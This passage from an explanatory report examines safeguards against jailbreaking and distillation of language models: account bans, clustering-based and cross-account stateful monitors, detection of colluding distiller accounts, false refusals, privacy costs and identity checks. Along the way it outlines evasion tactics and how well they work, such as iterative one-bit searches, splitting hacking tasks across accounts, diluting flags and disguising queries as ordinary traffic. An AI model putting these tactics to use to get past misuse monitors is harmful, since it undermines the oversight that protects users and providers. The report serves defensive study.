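Bans are therefore most effective against long searches that the classifier mostly blocks. In the one-bit search, each account would last only about 20 queries. If new accounts cost $1 each, the search would need $33,000 worth of them, a hundred times the $330 query bill. UK AISI's accounts were exempt from bans, so its bill didn't include replacement accounts.

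The same policy hardly affects someone who needs one harmful reply and can find it in 20 attempts. It also does little against distillers, whose individual questions look harmless. The campaigns that Anthropic described in February used about 24,000 accounts, 30 times the table's estimate, so flags of this kind can't have been the main reason they used so many.

Choosing k is difficult because honest customers get flagged too. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, a company that sends a million harmless queries a month gets about 500 flags, so it would reach a limit of ten and lose its account on the first day. The provider could instead limit the share of an account's queries that are flagged. An attacker might dilute the flags with harmless queries, but this takes time and money. Keeping 330,000 flags below 1% of the total takes 33 million queries, which is $16,500 at 0.05 cents each and 458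 days for one account at 50 a minute. Rate limits and bans therefore work better together than either does alone.

A rule that bans accounts based on the share of their requests that are flagged is still unfair to some people. Someone who studies viruses or tests network security for a living will get more flags than a novelist, and may lose an account for doing ordinary work.

Bans also depend on the classifier, because a harmful query that it misses adds no flag to the account. In November 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause suggests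 that Anthropic doesn't expect bans and monitoring to make up for a weak classifier.

### Judging similar queries together

An automated search sends a long series of similar queries. A classifier that checks each query separately can't detect the pattern, and the attacker can keep trying until one query gets through.

Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, tested a monitor that looks for such series. They took the design from Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. It works alongside an ordinary classifier, as follows:

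1. An embedding model turns each query into a list of numbers, so that queries with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. The monitor compares the new list with the average of each existing group. The query joins the closest group if the cosine of the angle between them is at least 0.6, and otherwise starts a new group.
3. When a group has five members, a language model reads a sample of them and decides whether they amount to an attack.
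4. If they do, the monitor blocks every later query that joins the group.

Suppose each embedding had only two numbers and one group's average was (1, 0). A query at (0.8, 0.6) has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with that average, so it joins the group. A query at (0.5, 0.87) has a cosine similarity of 0.5, so it starts a new group.

Once the monitor has blocked a group, every query in that group gets the same answer. These answers give a one-bit search no further information, because it relies on some queries passing and others not.

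Researchers first proposed monitoring for similar queries to protect image classifiers, where the task is easier because altered copies of a photograph stay close together in pixel values and few honest users send long series of near-identical photographs. With language models, attackers can reword text freely, and honest users often send similar requests. A text monitor therefore has to compare meanings and then judge whether a group of similar queries is harmful.

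Sabolić and colleagues attacked the monitor with 35 harmful requests. The one-bit search, with up to 250,000 queries per request, succeeded on 77% of them against the ordinary classifier alone and on none against the stateful monitor. The success rate of PAIR, one of the guided searches described earlier, fell from 80% to 9%. The one-bit search also failed on every request against a second monitor, which grouped queries by several features instead of one.

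When the researchers adapted their attacks to the monitor, success rates rose again, to as much as 100%.

A real provider has some advantages over the defender in these tests. The defender saw only a stream of queries without account information, so it couldn't use a shared customer, payment card or network to link them. It also relied on general-purpose models with written instructions, whereas a provider can train classifiers for the task.

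Other features of the tests make the results harder to apply to a real service. The runs that measured success contained no ordinary traffic, so the monitor never had to distinguish an attack from other users' requests. The tests also counted an attack as successful once the defence let the harmful request through, without checking whether a model would have answered it.

### Attacks divided among accounts

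Brown and colleagues designed their monitor for a different problem, in which an attacker splits a hacking task into pieces that look like routine engineering and gives them to AI agents through separate accounts. In their tests, a monitor that read one conversation at a time caught these split attacks only about a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of attack.

Their own monitor gives each conversation a suspicion score and groups it with similar ones from other accounts. Once a group has several moderately suspicious conversations, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together. The model can then refuse the current request even if it looks harmless by itself.

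The researchers hid attacks in simulated traffic with either 10 or 100 ordinary conversations for every harmful one. The table compares the two monitors at several settings.

| Ordinary conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Ordinary conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
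| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 85.0% | 4.30% |

An attack counts as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests, even if others had already gone through. In the slowest cases, attackers completed about 25 harmful steps before the cross-account monitor caught them, compared with 37 for the other monitor, which also caught fewer attacks at that setting.

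Monitoring across accounts helped at both traffic levels, but both monitors did worse in heavier traffic. Even the better one wrongly refused many ordinary conversations for each attack it found. With 272 harmful conversations among 27,200 ordinary ones, a false-refusal rate of 1.47% means about 400 wrong refusals. Harmful conversations are probably much rarer than one in a hundred on a large public service, so there would be even more wrong refusals for each attack found.

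The extra checking added almost no delay to about 99% of requests, because the language model processes only the groups that look suspicious.

Six people then spent two months making more than 100,000 attacks on successive versions of the monitor, with a full view of its scores and groups. The researchers used what they learned to improve the design. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreak attempts. People tend to reuse variants of the same idea even after switching accounts, so the monitor flagged their requests more often as related attempts accumulated. But Brown and colleagues write that stateful monitoring doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker who works hard enough at disguise can still complete part of a task.

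### Looking for distillers

Distillation gives a monitor less evidence than jailbreaking does. A language model that reads a group of jailbreak attempts can recognize their purpose, but a thousand mathematics questions from different accounts may come from a thousand ordinary users. The remaining evidence is that some accounts behave more alike than independent users would.

Khilar studied how well this evidence works when the attacker has hidden every network, payment and device link between accounts. Each week, the monitor summarizes the topics of each account's queries and compares them with recent ordinary traffic. It then searches for a group of accounts that differ from that traffic in the same direction, and raises an alarm if the group differs more from ordinary traffic than the groups found in past weeks did.

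Khilar used real conversations with ChatGPT, treating each IP address as an account, and added 50 colluding accounts that asked questions from public training datasets. Together they sent about 1,640 queries a week, or 33 each, so no single account was unusually active. Khilar developed the method on about a year of traffic, then stopped changing it and ran it once on 17 later weeks.

The monitor caught simple campaigns in 86–100% of those weeks, depending on the version, with false alarms in about 2%. In the earlier weeks, methods that examined one account at a time caught almost none. One version also caught many campaigns that mixed in ordinary questions.

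These rates come from tests in which colluders made up 14–50% of the accounts. A large provider's situation is much harder, because 50 colluders among 100,000 accounts would be only 0.05%. When colluders made up 2.5% or less of accounts, Khilar found no version that both detected campaigns reliably and kept false alarms low.

An alarm also identifies only part of a campaign. In the development weeks, 94–100% of the accounts that one version flagged were colluders, but it flagged only 12–31% of all the colluders. Banning the flagged accounts would leave most of the colluders active.

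Disguising queries as ordinary users' questions to escape detection made them less useful for training. 3,000 undisguised queries raised the mathematics score of Khilar's small student model by 10.4 percentage points. The best campaign that escaped every version of the monitor raised it by 4.4 points, or 42% as much.

The hidden campaigns improved the student by only 4 to 18 problems out of 400, so the comparison is rough. It also applies only when the student lacks the skill. When the student only had to learn the answer format, ordinary-looking questions worked just as well.

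Detection can also come too late. The monitor usually detected an undisguised campaign in its first week, but by then the student had gained 8.8 points. A campaign that needs millions of exchanges would lose much more if the provider stopped it after a week.

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) report better results in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* for a test that compares a batch of 1,500 incoming queries with past traffic. The test flagged every batch containing only attack queries, 59% of batches with 5% attack queries, and only 0.3% of ordinary batches. But the ordinary batches came from the same pool of queries as the past traffic. When Khilar tried the same kind of test on real traffic, where topics change from week to week, it raised false alarms in 11.6% of weeks, although the threshold was meant to allow 1%.

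### When ordinary users behave alike

False alarms are hard to avoid because honest users' queries can look coordinated too. Hundreds of students ask about the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's software may send the same template from several accounts. A monitor can therefore pick out an attack campaign only in weeks when it looks at least as unusual as every ordinary group.

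Suppose that a group of ordinary users behaves exactly like the campaign in a share π of all weeks. A monitor that catches the campaign with probability β must also raise an alarm in a share β of those weeks. Its false-alarm rate is then at least πβ, and keeping that rate below α requires

β ≤ α/π.

If such groups appear in 20% of weeks and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, it can catch the campaign in at most 5% of the weeks. A better monitor can't raise this limit unless it uses information other than the queries. Davies and colleagues make the same kind of argument about fine-tuning data.

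Monitoring can flag people who are legitimately testing a model. When Khilar simulated honest groups running a mathematics benchmark from three or ten accounts, the monitor raised an alarm in about 80% of the development weeks, as often as for distillation. The monitor detects a coordinated change of topic, which both evaluators and distillers cause.

Relays may be the hardest case to detect, because real users wrote the questions. If relay accounts also combine those questions the way ordinary accounts do, no monitor that uses only queries can distinguish the two kinds of account. Khilar didn't simulate a relay, so it is unknown whether real relays leave a trace, such as many people's conversations mixed together in one account.

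If a campaign differs even slightly from ordinary traffic, patience helps the defender. The theory of sequential testing that gave the number of replies an attacker needs also gives the number of weeks a monitor needs, roughly

ln(1/α) / D,

where D measures how much one week's score shifts the odds towards the truth on average, in natural-log units. With α = 1% and D = 0.5, detection takes about nine weeks. A disguise that halves D doubles the wait but doesn't make the campaign invisible.

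Account information can help much more. When Khilar assumed that the provider had already identified 30% of the colluders by other means, comparing behaviour raised the total to 96–100%. This figure is optimistic because the method relied on the campaign's size being known and on thresholds that a provider couldn't set in advance. But it suggests that queries are more useful for extending a list of suspicious accounts than for starting one.

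Real campaigns sometimes make linking easy. According to Khilar, Anthropic connected the accounts in the 151-million-exchange campaign because they all used one fixed prompt.

Khilar suggests that providers also use rate limits to test suspicious groups of accounts, by slowing a group at randomly chosen times and checking whether its work moves to other accounts. In simulations, this exposed every campaign that moved its work, but it also flagged honest teams with backup accounts 82–98% of the time. The test needs about three months of weekly trials.

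Anthropic reports much larger effects from its deployed defences. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods reduced the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) attributes the fall to limits on access to Claude's reasoning, and the quoted figure measures reasoning tokens. The fall may therefore come more from hiding Claude's reasoning than from detecting distillers' accounts, and distillers can still train on the answers. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, according to 杨 (2026), *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*.

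These are Anthropic's own measurements and can cover only the campaigns it has found, so a relay it never noticed would be missing from the figures both before and after the change.

### What honest users pay

The stateful monitor that Sabolić and colleagues tested blocked 3.5% of harmless queries, ten times the 0.35% that the classifier alone blocked. If the errors occurred at random, someone who sent 20 harmless queries would have a 51% chance of being blocked at least once, compared with 7% for the classifier alone.

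However, the monitor blocks whole groups of similar queries, so everyone who asks about one topic may be wrongly refused while most people notice nothing. Attackers can also use this to harm a service without getting anything past its safeguards. In the same study, 250 hostile queries, or 0.1% of all traffic, increased the block rate for harmless queries by 5.2 percentage points. Providers should therefore be slow to ban an account just because its queries were in a blocked group.

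Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) gives a false-positive rate below 0.1% for Anthropic's new defences. They could still wrongly block up to 1,000 of every million honest requests, and Anthropic may charge for a blocked request even though the customer gets no answer.

Stateful monitoring is worse for privacy than a rate limit, which needs only a count for each account. A monitor has to store information about everyone's queries and compare it across customers. The designs above couldn't store only embeddings, because a language model has to read some of the original queries to judge a group. A provider that promises to delete a customer's text immediately could keep that promise only by leaving the customer out of the monitoring.

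Khilar also warns that pooling queries can leak information between users. For example, if a harmless question is suddenly blocked, the person who asked it might infer that others have been asking something similar. Khilar recommends that a human review each alarm before the provider acts on it. This protects honest users from automatic bans, but an employee may then read their conversations.

Identity checks make each new account more expensive. If a check raised the price of an account from $1 to $50, the 33,000 accounts needed for the one-bit search would cost $1.65 million. That would stop most individuals, but a company that wants to distill a model could still afford 5,380 accounts, the number in the Moonshot relay, for about $269,000.

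Checks are also easier to pass with someone else's identity. Some distillers used stolen cards or keys, and others bought access from resellers. When access is resold, the provider may verify the reseller without learning who sends the queries. A provider could require its resellers to identify their customers, but then more companies would hold sensitive documents about people who have done nothing wrong.

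Honest users bear most of the burden of identity checks because they vastly outnumber attackers. Some have no suitable documents, and others, such as journalists or researchers who test a company's product without its approval, have good reasons to stay anonymous. A provider can limit the harm by asking for identification only from customers who want high rate limits or access to riskier capabilities. Anonymous accounts would still be available for small jobs, but an attacker would need a great many of them to run a long search.
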